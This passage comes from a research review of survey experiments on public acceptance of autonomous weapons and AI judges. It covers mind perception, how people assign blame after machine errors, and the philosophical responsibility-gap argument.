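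| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| Cluster munition instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

By these figures, switching from conventional to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons lowered approval by more than the largest increase in deaths did, although Allison and colleagues call the number of deaths the main influence on support. On average, respondents rated a nuclear strike that would kill "some" people below a conventional strike that would kill "a massive amount". When a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than the alternative, 76% still chose the alternative.

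Fear of retaliation doesn't explain this well. Respondents were about as likely to expect a serious counterattack after a conventional strike (87.1%) as after a chemical one (87.6%). Some may have doubted that a nuclear bomb would kill only "some" people, or thought of radiation and the breaking of a long-standing norm, so describing the same outcome for each weapon doesn't ensure that readers imagine the same outcome.

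The nuclear strike experiment did not include autonomous weapons, so it can't show whether people put them in the same class as nuclear weapons. The drone experiment suggests that most people don't yet. Only 38% rejected the autonomous drone when its risk of misidentification was modestly lower, half the share who rejected the more effective nuclear strike. However, the drone's advantage was fewer mistaken killings of civilians, while the nuclear weapon's was a better chance of destroying a factory, which respondents cared about less than deaths.

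Aversion to autonomous weapons might also grow. Allison and colleagues point out that newer military technologies may not have faced the public backlash and persistent campaigning that helped make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons unacceptable. If campaigners make autonomous weapons unacceptable too, a small advantage in accuracy may no longer change many people's minds. Routine use in several wars could instead reduce the aversion.

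### How much better the machine must be

The drone experiment gave each person one pair of risks, so it can estimate thresholds only by comparing groups. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) registers a study that asks each person for their threshold directly. Chan and Kurtis planned to survey about 1,500 American adults between May 15 and 29, 2026, but do not appear to have published results yet.

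The plan assigns a quarter of participants to each of four systems: an AI weapon or an AI judge, either fully autonomous or under human oversight. Participants first say whether they would accept the AI system in place of human decision-makers if the two had equal results. They then see improvements of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and the survey records when they switch to the machine. Those who still refuse at 30% see improvements of up to 100%.

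Each participant goes through this sequence for three kinds of benefit. For the weapon, these are military success, protection of civilians and lower cost. For the judge, they are public safety, equal treatment of different groups and lower cost. A "never-switcher" is someone who refuses every offer for all three benefits. This would separate people who want a better machine from people whose objections persist however capable the technology becomes. Friis and Riley (2026) call the second kind principle-based objections in *Performance or Principle*, a study of resistance to AI in American jobs.

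Participants also say how much worse a system may be in one respect if it is better in another. For example, a participant might accept slightly less military success in return for better protection of civilians. If people refuse to give up any civilian protection for a cheaper weapon but will give up some for a more effective one, they consider saving money a less acceptable reason for using AI than winning.

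Comparing weapons with judges is useful because both can take away something that no later correction fully restores. If the same share of people refuse both however well the machines perform, they may object to machines having power over people in general. If far more refuse the weapon, killing probably matters in itself. But the plan defines human oversight as a person who "authorizes or can override each decision". This covers both a human in the loop, who must approve each decision, and a human on the loop, who can only step in to override it, so participants who accept oversight could be imagining very different amounts of control.

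An escalating series of offers can also influence the answers. After refusing three or four times, some people may give in because they feel they should accept at some point, while others may keep refusing in order to stay consistent. Comparing their answers with those of a group that saw only the 20% offer would help show whether this happened. In the drone experiment, each respondent saw only one pair of risks, which avoids this problem but can't identify anyone's threshold.

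Chan and Kurtis add a donation task to see whether participants will act on their opposition. They set aside $100 for Stop Killer Robots in the weapon groups and for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law in the judge groups. Participants can leave the donation unchanged, halve it, cancel it, raise it by half, double it, or let a computer decide at random. They earn a 75-cent bonus for leaving it unchanged, 50 cents for changing it by $50, and nothing for cancelling or doubling it, so those who double it give up 75 cents to support the cause.

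Doubling the donation is a tiny sacrifice because the researchers carry out the choice of only one randomly selected participant. With 1,500 people, the expected cost is a twentieth of a cent. Participants' choices could still have a consequence, but the task barely tests how much they would pay for their principles. Also, one organisation campaigns specifically against autonomous weapons while the other works on civil rights in general, so a participant might double the donation to the civil rights group without having a strong view of AI judges.

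People's predictions about whether they would change their minds suggest more fixed opposition than the drone experiment does. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. Such answers may reflect real moral convictions, but it is also easy to say you won't change your mind when the benefit is unspecified, since "beneficial" could mean a little more convenience or thousands of lives saved. Chan and Kurtis's series of specific offers could show how many people would actually keep their view.

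### Whether respondents believe the figures

These experiments work as intended only if people believe the error rates they read. Rosendorf and colleagues asked respondents to recall the percentage, which checks attention but not belief. Someone can remember reading that the autonomous drone is just as accurate and still doubt it.

If people start out expecting an 18-point difference in risk, as the 300 Americans did on average, and half believe a statement that there is none, they will still expect a nine-point difference. Some of the 86% who chose the human pilot at equal risk may have done so because they still thought the drone was riskier. The same doubt could account for some of the third who rejected the autonomous drone even when it had a large advantage. In both cases the experiment would overstate the objection to machines as such.

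Researchers could check for this by asking respondents for their own estimate after they read the figures. They could also show some people the manufacturer's figures and others an independent inspector's. If support rose only with the inspector's figures, trust in institutions would matter as much as the machine's performance.

A percentage in a text also has less emotional force than a mistake people see or hear about. Experiments on civilian tasks have found that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's. An army might report that its autonomous drones kill fewer civilians than its pilots do, and then lose public support over footage of one mistaken strike. Experiments that give respondents only a percentage can't show how they would react to such footage.

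### Whether real weapons could supply them

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones flew toward the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, guided by AI and beyond their operators' control. According to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), developers had trained the drones to attack fuel canisters, and the drones found some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

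The case shows that such weapons can kill civilians by mistake, but not how often they do. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many comparable attacks killed no civilians. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia may not count as misidentification, the only kind of error in the drone experiment, because the drone seems to have failed in flight rather than mistaken its target. Moffett adds that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. A drone could therefore correctly recognise every target its developers told it to attack and still kill people unlawfully.

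GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, judges that the autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. If so, the more accurate machine described in these experiments does not yet exist for the places where mistakes would kill the most people. A weapon used against warships at sea might well meet the standard, but its record there would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a village.

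Testing could provide some of the missing numbers. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* draws on the experience of car makers, who found faults on real roads that had not shown up before. It warns against relying on simulation alone and calls for physical test ranges and shared evaluation standards. But a test range has no frightened civilians and no enemy trying to deceive the sensors. Wartime records cover those conditions, though an independent investigator would have to establish who died in each attack. Commanders would also have to use piloted and autonomous drones on similar missions, because if pilots got all the difficult missions, they would look worse than the machine even if they were better.

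Even with good records, a small advantage is hard to prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that a piloted drone misidentifies targets in 12% of strikes and an autonomous one in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an army would need verified results from about 3,800 strikes with each drone. If the autonomous drone's rate were only 4%, about 180 strikes with each would be enough. In the experiment, a modest advantage was enough to make a majority favor the machine, but a real army might need years to show that its machine had one. By then its engineers would probably have updated the software, and the enemy would have learned new ways to mislead it.

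## Experiments on the mind people see in a machine

In the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, about a third of respondents chose the human pilot even after reading that the machine was much less likely to kill civilians by mistake. Some psychologists think people reject a machine in such cases because they don't believe it has the kind of mind a moral decision requires.

The idea builds on a 2007 survey in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people what each of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, could do and feel. The answers varied mainly in two respects, agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling). According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), the survey participants placed the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but rated its experience about the same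 as a dead person's.

Researchers had mostly used agency to explain why people hold someone responsible, and experience to explain why they want to protect someone from harm. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), argue that people expect both from anyone who makes a moral decision. An officer considering a strike near a school has to foresee what the missile will do, which takes agency. On this theory, people also want the officer to feel something at the thought of dead children, because they regard empathy as part of moral judgment. Machines seem to lack some of the agency required and almost all of the experience.

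### Driving, parole, surgery and air strikes

Bigman and Gray recruited Americans and Canadians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In most of their studies, each person read about either a human or a machine making a decision. They rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether someone should forbid it from deciding. The average of these ratings measures how acceptable they found the decision-maker. For life-and-death driving decisions, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80.

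The parole study compared a committee of experts and community representatives with a supercomputer called CompNet. In the medical studies, a child hit by a car faced permanent paralysis, and either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp chose an operation with a 5% risk of death. In the military studies, a drone spotted a man in a crowded Baghdad suburb who matched the description of a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decided to fire, and the missile missed the man and killed four children on their way to school. In another version, the missile killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders.

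People rated the machine lower in all of these studies, even when the child recovered fully. In the military study with two outcomes, success raised the ratings of the colonel and the computer by similar amounts. The dislike of machines that decide is therefore not just a reaction to bad results. But one good result is little evidence of how often a machine errs. A participant could be glad that the operation worked and still think HealthComp's decision was risky, so these studies rule out fear of mistakes less well than experiments that state an error rate.

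Bigman and Gray also didn't test decisions without a moral side, such as how to manage a warehouse. People may dislike machines making those decisions too, in which case a theory about morality would explain only part of the aversion.

### How much of the gap perceived mind accounts for

Participants also rated the decision-maker's agency (its ability to think, plan and communicate) and experience (its ability to feel things such as pain, fear and happiness). In the parole study, CompNet scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the committee scored 3.88 and 3.70.

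Bigman and Gray then used a statistical method called mediation analysis to divide the gap in acceptability into parts. If people who see more agency in a decision-maker also find it more acceptable, the analysis attributes some of the gap to the machine's lower agency. It does the same for experience and leaves a remainder that neither rating accounts for. Their estimates, converted into points on the five-point scale, are below.

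| Decision | Machine | Human | Gap | Linked to agency | Linked to experience | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Surgery, child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| Strike, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Same strike, text does not mention compassion | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
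| Strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding. The remainder is statistically significant only for parole and for the strike with combined outcomes. For the successful operation, the part linked to experience could be due to chance.

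By these estimates, perceived mind accounts for more than half of the gap in every study, and sometimes for all of it. The relative weight of agency and experience varies a lot, with agency mattering more for parole and experience more for air strikes. Bigman and Gray did not predict this pattern, and the samples are too small to show whether it is real.

These results call for caution because almost no participants thought the machines could feel anything. In the strike study with two outcomes, CompNet's average rating for experience was 1.10, with a standard deviation of only 0.22. The analysis therefore can't easily separate the effect of a decision-maker having no feelings from the effect of its being a computer.

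Approval may also affect how much mind people perceive. In the same study, participants credited both the colonel and the computer with more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89 on average) than when it failed (2.56). The strike's success couldn't have improved the decision-maker's mind, so participants seem to have seen more mind in it because the result was good. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports similar evidence from experiments on car crashes, in which the moral agency participants saw in a driver depended more on the choice the driver made than on whether the driver was a human or an AI.

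A further experiment by Bigman and Gray avoids this problem by randomly varying the mind described, though it was a human's. Participants read about a Colonel Jones with high or low agency and high or low experience. The colonel scored 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and the difference for experience was nearly as large (3.24 against 2.76). People evidently care whether an officer who orders a strike can think and feel. But even with low agency or low experience, the colonel scored well above CompNet's 1.90 in a similar scenario. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that people object to something about a machine besides its lack of feelings.

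### What made the machine more acceptable

People were more willing to involve the machine when it only gave advice. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people a choice for the child's operation, 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after a recommendation from HealthComp, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and only 4 wanted HealthComp to decide. In the polls on weapons, most Americans also seem to accept machines that support human decisions.

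Making HealthComp seem able to feel hardly changed how acceptable people found it. Some participants heard it describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The emotional version scored higher for experience, though still only 1.95 out of 5, and its acceptability was 2.43, against 2.29 for the unemotional version. Bigman and Gray's analysis suggests that two opposing effects nearly cancelled out. Higher ratings for mind were associated with a gain in acceptability of about 0.56 points, while something else about the emotional version was associated with a loss of about 0.42. They suspect the loss came from unease at a machine that seems too human, but they did not measure that unease.

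Greater skill increased support for the machine only when participants compared it directly with a doctor. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the machine, HealthComp, over the doctor, Dr. Jones. When HealthComp succeeded 95% of the time, 72% chose it. In another version, each participant read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then rated only one decision-maker. A 95% success rate did not significantly raise the rating of either the machine or the doctor, so people may pay little attention to performance when they evaluate a single decision-maker.

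This may help explain why so many people supported the autonomous drone when its advantage was modest, since Rosendorf and colleagues also asked people to choose between two options. Most polls ask about one weapon on its own, so proof that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes might persuade people who compare them with pilots without changing poll results much.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the whole series. Other researchers have found parts of the pattern, including the effect of greater skill in a direct choice, but have proposed explanations that don't involve feelings. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews evidence that people hold machines to a much stricter standard of accuracy. A representative German sample thought that human experts get 20–30% of predictions about loan defaults or reoffending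 wrong, but wanted machines to get fewer than 10% wrong. Patients also prefer human doctors because they expect AI to misunderstand their particular circumstances. Someone with that worry would probably rate a machine's ability to think as low, so some of what Bigman and Gray count as perceived mind may be doubt about competence.

### Whether people will judge a machine at all

A person can refuse to let a machine decide and still have a view on what it should do. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys of such views. Respondents read about an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot who had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching it put a child's life at risk, while cancelling the strike risked a terrorist attack.

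Many respondents did not accept that a machine could be judged morally. While 72% were comfortable judging the AI, 51% were comfortable judging the autonomous drone. Among those who were, more than 80% said that the machine should launch, and respondents said the same of the human pilot. The AI and the drone made the same decision, but respondents may have been more willing to judge the AI because "AI" suggests something that reasons, while "drone" suggests an aircraft.

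Malle and colleagues conclude that people apply the same norms to humans and machines, but this holds only for respondents who were willing to judge the machine. The analysis left out nearly half of those who read about the drone. This undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because those who remained may differ from the people who read about the pilot. Respondents who see a drone as a mere tool might have had quite different views about letting it fire.

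People don't always apply the same norms to robots and humans. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes earlier work by Malle and others in which people found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. It also describes a study by Komatsu and others that found no such difference.

Respondents agreed about what to do, but how much they blamed the decision-maker for launching rather than cancelling depended on whether it was human. Malle and colleagues attribute this to the justifications people could think of. A pilot belongs to a chain of command and can point to orders or the approval of superiors. Respondents less readily pictured a machine in a chain of command, so they explained and excused its choices differently.

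More recent data show that people can hold a machine responsible without seeing much mind in it. Ladak and colleagues had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, such as a rock, an ant and a corporation, on scales from 0 to 100. The AI systems averaged between 22 and 39 for agency and between 5 and 17 for experience. Participants also rated moral agency, meaning how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it deserves to be held responsible. The AI systems' scores on this measure ranged from 23 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 55 for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, which was level with a chimpanzee.

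The AI systems that scored higher on agency and experience tended to score higher on moral agency too, as the theory predicts. But Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest on agency and relatively low on moral agency, probably because a board-game program, unlike a car, can't kill anyone. People may hold a machine responsible partly because of the harm it could do, whatever they think of its mind. If so, they could blame an autonomous weapon severely and still think it has no feelings.

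### Looks, words and stated abilities

Researchers have made machines seem more human by changing how they look, how they talk or how others talk about them, and by telling people what the machines can think or feel. Researchers often use results from one method as evidence about another, although a robot with a face, a chatbot that says "I'm sorry" and a computer described as feeling guilt give people quite different information.

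A machine's appearance can change both how people judge its choices morally and how comfortable they are with it. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) describes a 2016 experiment by Malle and others in which people judged a more humanlike robot's choices in a trolley dilemma more as they would a human's. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which people saw more capacity for thought in humanlike robots and were therefore more willing to punish them. They also cite work on the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2014 experiment by Waytz and others in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features, but these included a name and a voice, so the result isn't about looks alone.

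Conversation seems to have similar effects. In a 2012 study described by Millar and Moon, a robot called Robovie chatted with participants, complimented them, tried to joke and then wrongly denied them a $20 prize. Participants held Robovie less accountable than they would a person but more accountable than they would a vending machine. Afterwards, 63% said they could trust it and 50% said it was conscious. Every participant had the long chat, so the study can't show how much the chat affected these judgments.

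Darling's 2015 experiment varied how a robot was described. Participants had to crush a small bug-like robot with a mallet, and they hesitated longer if they had heard a story about it, for example that it had a name and "likes to play". Language has a similar effect with chatbots. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), Kang and colleagues found that people saw more consciousness in an AI that reflected on itself and expressed emotions. These changes in wording don't require any change in what the machine can do. If Bigman and Gray are right about HealthComp's emotional voice, such language can also make people uneasy.

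Zhang and colleagues varied only the stated abilities. They told 625 British participants about "Alice", who was either a human or a machine with high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants read nine short scenarios, in which Alice gave women smaller raises or dug up a grave by accident, for instance, and rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each act was. With every rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the judgments fitted these equations:

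- Human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention
- Machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

People judged humans more by their intentions and machines more by the harm they caused. For an act with a harm of 0.5, going from wholly unintentional to fully intentional raises its wrongness by 0.485 for a human (0.372 + 0.226 × 0.5) but only 0.295 for a machine. With intention held at 0.5, raising harm from 0 to 1 increases wrongness by 0.317 for a human and 0.413 for a machine.

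Zhang and colleagues found that describing a machine as having more agency moved judgments of it closer to judgments of humans, but describing it as having more experience, or capacity to feel, did not. This fits poorly with the idea that feelings are half of what people look for. However, participants judged how wrong an act was, not whether the machine should have been allowed to decide, and most of the scenarios involved no deaths. People could care much more about whether a machine has feelings when it fires missiles than when it sets salaries.

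People can also find a machine unnerving if they think it can feel, according to research by Gray and Wegner cited by Bigman and Gray. In other work, cited by Ladak and colleagues, the more agency or experience people saw in a robot, the more responsibility they assigned it for its choices in moral dilemmas. A defence company that advertised a weapon's capacity for moral reasoning might therefore reassure some buyers, disturb others and shift more of the blame to the machine when something went wrong.

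### Humanlike wording in surveys about weapons

Millar and Moon warn that surveys on weapons can trigger these reactions by accident. Describing a robot as a protector may make respondents feel sympathy for it, and an earlier question about soldiers may lead them to picture the robot as a soldier. By this reasoning, Horowitz's question about weapons that "protect" sailors may have made the weapon sound like a comrade, as well as reminding people of lives at risk. Millar and Moon stress that researchers still have to test whether such effects matter in practice. Carpenter's comparison of "killer robots" with milder terms found no such effect, but it tested a threatening label, not a friendly one.

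The name CompNet might have affected Bigman and Gray's results. It sounds a lot like Skynet, the computer that launches a nuclear strike in *The Terminator*, which they mention in their introduction. The gap between human and machine was 1.12 to 1.63 points in the studies that called the machine CompNet and 0.45 to 0.90 points in those that called it HealthComp. Parole and air strikes differ from surgery in many ways, so the name may not be the cause. Repeating the strike study with a blandly named computer would be an easy way to find out.

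### Whether chatbots have changed the mind people see

Survey estimates of how many people think a chatbot has feelings or consciousness vary widely. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), a philosophical analysis, reports that most participants in two recent surveys said ChatGPT was conscious. But Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey in which only 10% thought it was sentient. Participants in their own study rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's.

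Much of the disagreement comes from the questions asked. Colombatto and Fleming ran one of the two surveys behind the "most participants" claim. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* reports more carefully that most people in their survey gave at least some probability that ChatGPT is conscious. Someone who answers 5% belongs to that majority but thinks ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious. Consciousness is also broader than sentience. It covers any subjective experience, such as seeing a white wall, while the American survey defined sentience as having positive and negative experiences.

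Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often saw more consciousness in it. Using it may have changed their minds, or people who find it lifelike may enjoy using it more. An earlier study by Jacobs and others, cited by Ladak and colleagues, comes closer to showing an effect of exposure. Participants rated ChatGPT higher for agency and experience after seeing three short prompts and its replies, though it is unclear whether the increase lasted.

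*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion as they got to know a new chatbot. Their perceptions of the new chatbot changed significantly from week to week, but did not move steadily closer to their perceptions of their own companion. Ratings of the two chatbots' capacity to feel differed by 0.77 points at the first of four measurements and 0.90 at the last. More contact with a chatbot evidently does not always make it seem more like a familiar companion. The results provide little evidence about people who use chatbots for tasks such as writing emails, because the participants had chosen to have an AI companion.

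A rough comparison suggests that people's reports have changed little over time. In 2018, Bigman and Gray's participants rated their two computers between 2 and 7 for experience on a scale from 0 to 100, except when one described its own emotions. In the data that Ladak and colleagues published in 2025, ratings of ChatGPT were still indistinguishable from those of a rock. The questions and samples differ, and chatbots have improved a great deal since 2018, but there is no good evidence that everyday use has convinced most people that machines can feel.

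Direct questions may miss part of the change. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reviews evidence that people often treat machines as if they had minds, especially when their attention is stretched, but deny that machines have minds when asked. Someone may thank a chatbot every day and still rate its feelings at zero. It's unclear which of these reactions would matter for weapons. A voter answering a poll has time to reflect, but an officer with seconds to approve a target may trust a system that talks like a colleague.

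### How people see the target

Concern about minds in war also applies to the person under attack. In 2024 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that remote weapons "dehumanize" their targets and reduce them to data points. If that makes the public more willing to accept killing, the weapons themselves would be partly responsible for public support for them. Lushenko (2025) points out in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that nobody had tested this claim.

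There is strong evidence that people who see others as less than human are more likely to support violence against them, but not that drones or autonomous weapons make people see their targets this way. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* combined earlier studies covering 128,022 people and found that dehumanization is a particularly strong predictor of support for violence. An experiment on 753 Americans also showed that dehumanization can cause such support. These findings concern conflicts between groups of people, so they don't show whether using such weapons leads anyone to dehumanize the targets.

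Lushenko distinguishes two ways this could happen. Officials may compare enemies to animals, which stirs up contempt and disgust. Or a screen or an algorithm may reduce people to objects or data, so that observers feel little. The campaigners worry mainly about the second effect, which could in principle be stronger when software chooses the target, because then no person has to look at the human being on the screen.

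In earlier experiments, Lushenko and colleagues varied the skin colour, location, sex and role of people killed in American drone strikes. None of these details raised support, which was highest in the groups that read none of them. Lushenko suggests that people may find a strike harder to approve when they know more about the target. That would fit the campaigners' fear, but respondents who read no details may also have imagined a more obviously guilty target.

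In a newer survey experiment with Americans and Israelis, the same team varies how targets are presented, in words or pictures, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a June conference abstract that appears to describe the American part, gives the design but no results. To test the campaigners' claim fully, the researchers would also have to ask respondents how they view the target after reading about each weapon, because a difference in support alone could just as well come from distrust of the machine.

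## Experiments on who gets the blame

When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, observers have to decide whom to blame, whether or not they think the weapon has a mind. Some philosophers argue that in certain cases it would be unfair to blame anyone. Experiments can show whom people do blame, and whether they blame a commander less when a machine made the decision, but they can't settle whether those philosophers are right.

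### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias set out the argument in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, trace it to an old principle that people are to blame only for what they could sufficiently control. If a wheel comes off a car that the driver has had checked regularly, the driver is not to blame for the crash. With that principle spelled out, the argument has five steps:

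1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns from experience can do things that its programmers, owners and users could neither predict nor control.
3. So for some of the harms such a machine causes, it is unfair to blame any person.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine. Sparrow's reason is that anyone who is morally responsible must be open to punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
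5. For some harms, therefore, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmer or the commander would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He adds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for enemy deaths, and concludes that states must not use such weapons. According to Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Matthias concluded that society must either accept learning machines along with harms that nobody answers for, or give up the machines and their benefits.

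Many critics reject the third step. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do still knows that it is unpredictable and chooses to launch it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm compares people in this position to supervisors, who sometimes have to answer for what their subordinates do. Programmers who skip tests or ignore known faults are negligent in the ordinary sense.

These replies work well when someone has been careless. They are weaker in the case that *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) describes, where everyone has taken reasonable care to foresee failures and the weapon still carries out an indiscriminate attack. A critic can answer that the deaths are then a terrible accident, like the crash after the wheel came off, and that accidents without a culprit are nothing new. Sparrow designed his example to block this answer by having the aircraft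 bomb its victims deliberately and for a reason. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a machine can commit an atrocity or can only malfunction. Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps may occur but think the benefits of some autonomous systems outweigh them.

In 2016 Danaher added that people who see a harm want to punish someone for it, so if no suitable person exists, there will be a "retribution gap". Angry people may then turn on someone innocent, or a manufacturer may encourage them to blame the robot. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and residents later attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes this as a possible example of a retribution gap.

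### A war crime by a human or a machine

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their vignette, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

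Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But they were willing to assign the machine some responsibility. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan.

Participants held General Smith more responsible when he sent the machine than when he sent Woods, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. In the United States and Germany, his average rating was clearly above the midpoint only when the pilot was a machine. Kneer and Christen contradict this finding later in the article, where they write that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system. However, participants did hold the general who sent EMEX2 less responsible than they held Woods for bombing the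 soldiers.

The pilot's rating fell about as much as the general's rose, so the average of the two hardly changed. Kneer and Christen take this as a sign of a strong desire for retribution. That goes beyond what they measured, because they asked about moral responsibility, not punishment, and someone can hold a general responsible without wanting him punished. With only about 100 people in each country, the study could also have missed a modest fall in the average. Even if the average stayed the same, participants assigned part of the responsibility to a machine, which no court can try.

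The experiment also tests only part of Sparrow's argument. He argues that neither the commander nor the programmer is to blame, but participants could not rate a programmer or a manufacturer. Some of the blame they assigned to EMEX2 may have been meant for the people who built it.

### The drone operator and the general

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much control a human or a machine had over a military system, and measured how much people trusted the system and how much they blamed the drone operator after a mistake that killed civilians. More machine autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was, but it lowered their interpersonal trust in it (the kind people normally place in one another) and made them blame the operator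 less.

Zwald and colleagues' finding on reliability is surprising, because the 300 Americans who gave estimates to Rosendorf and colleagues expected far more mistakes from an autonomous drone than from a piloted one. But those people gave figures for both drones, and comparing the two may have encouraged them to look for a difference. If Zwald and colleagues are right, people can become less comfortable with a weapon as it gains autonomy without thinking it works worse.

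Their finding on blame seems to conflict with the German, Japanese and American ratings of General Smith, whom participants held more responsible when a machine flew the aircraft, but the two results could both fit the principle that blame depends on control. As a machine takes over an operator's work, the operator controls less of what happens. The general still decides what to send, and sending a machine that makes its own decisions may look riskier than sending an experienced pilot. The comparison is loose because one study concerned a mistake and the other a deliberate crime.

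A University of Houston thesis, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, found that people tend to blame the human for unintended deaths regardless of how autonomous the drone is. This can be true even if the human gets less blame as the drone becomes more autonomous. In a hypothetical example, people rate the operator's blame at 80 out of 100 when the operator does everything. When the machine does most of the work, they rate the operator's blame at 60 and the machine's at 40. The operator still gets more blame than the machine, but a quarter less than before.

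### When a person and a machine share the controls

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied how people divide blame when a semi-autonomous car kills a pedestrian. In such a car, one driver, human or machine, steers while the other monitors and can take over. Weapons with a human on the loop divide the work in much the same way.

In one kind of crash, the first driver is on a safe course and the second wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with no significant difference between human and machine drivers. People are therefore not generally reluctant to blame a machine.

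In the other kind of crash, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second fails to intervene, so both are at fault. The table shows the ratings for this kind of crash in the second of the three studies, apparently on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings combine blame with causal responsibility, and the machine's score combines ratings of the car and its manufacturer. The human's scores are calculated from the study's regression results.

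| Who controls the car | Human | Machine and manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Human steers, machine can take over | 73 | 49 |
| Machine steers, human can take over | 70 | 60 |
| Machine alone | not reported | 76 |

The human got about the same score in either role. The machine's score depended heavily on whether a human was there to share the blame, falling from 76 when it drove alone to 60 when a person was supposed to be watching. In the first study, a machine acting as the main driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human, although it made the same mistake in both cases.

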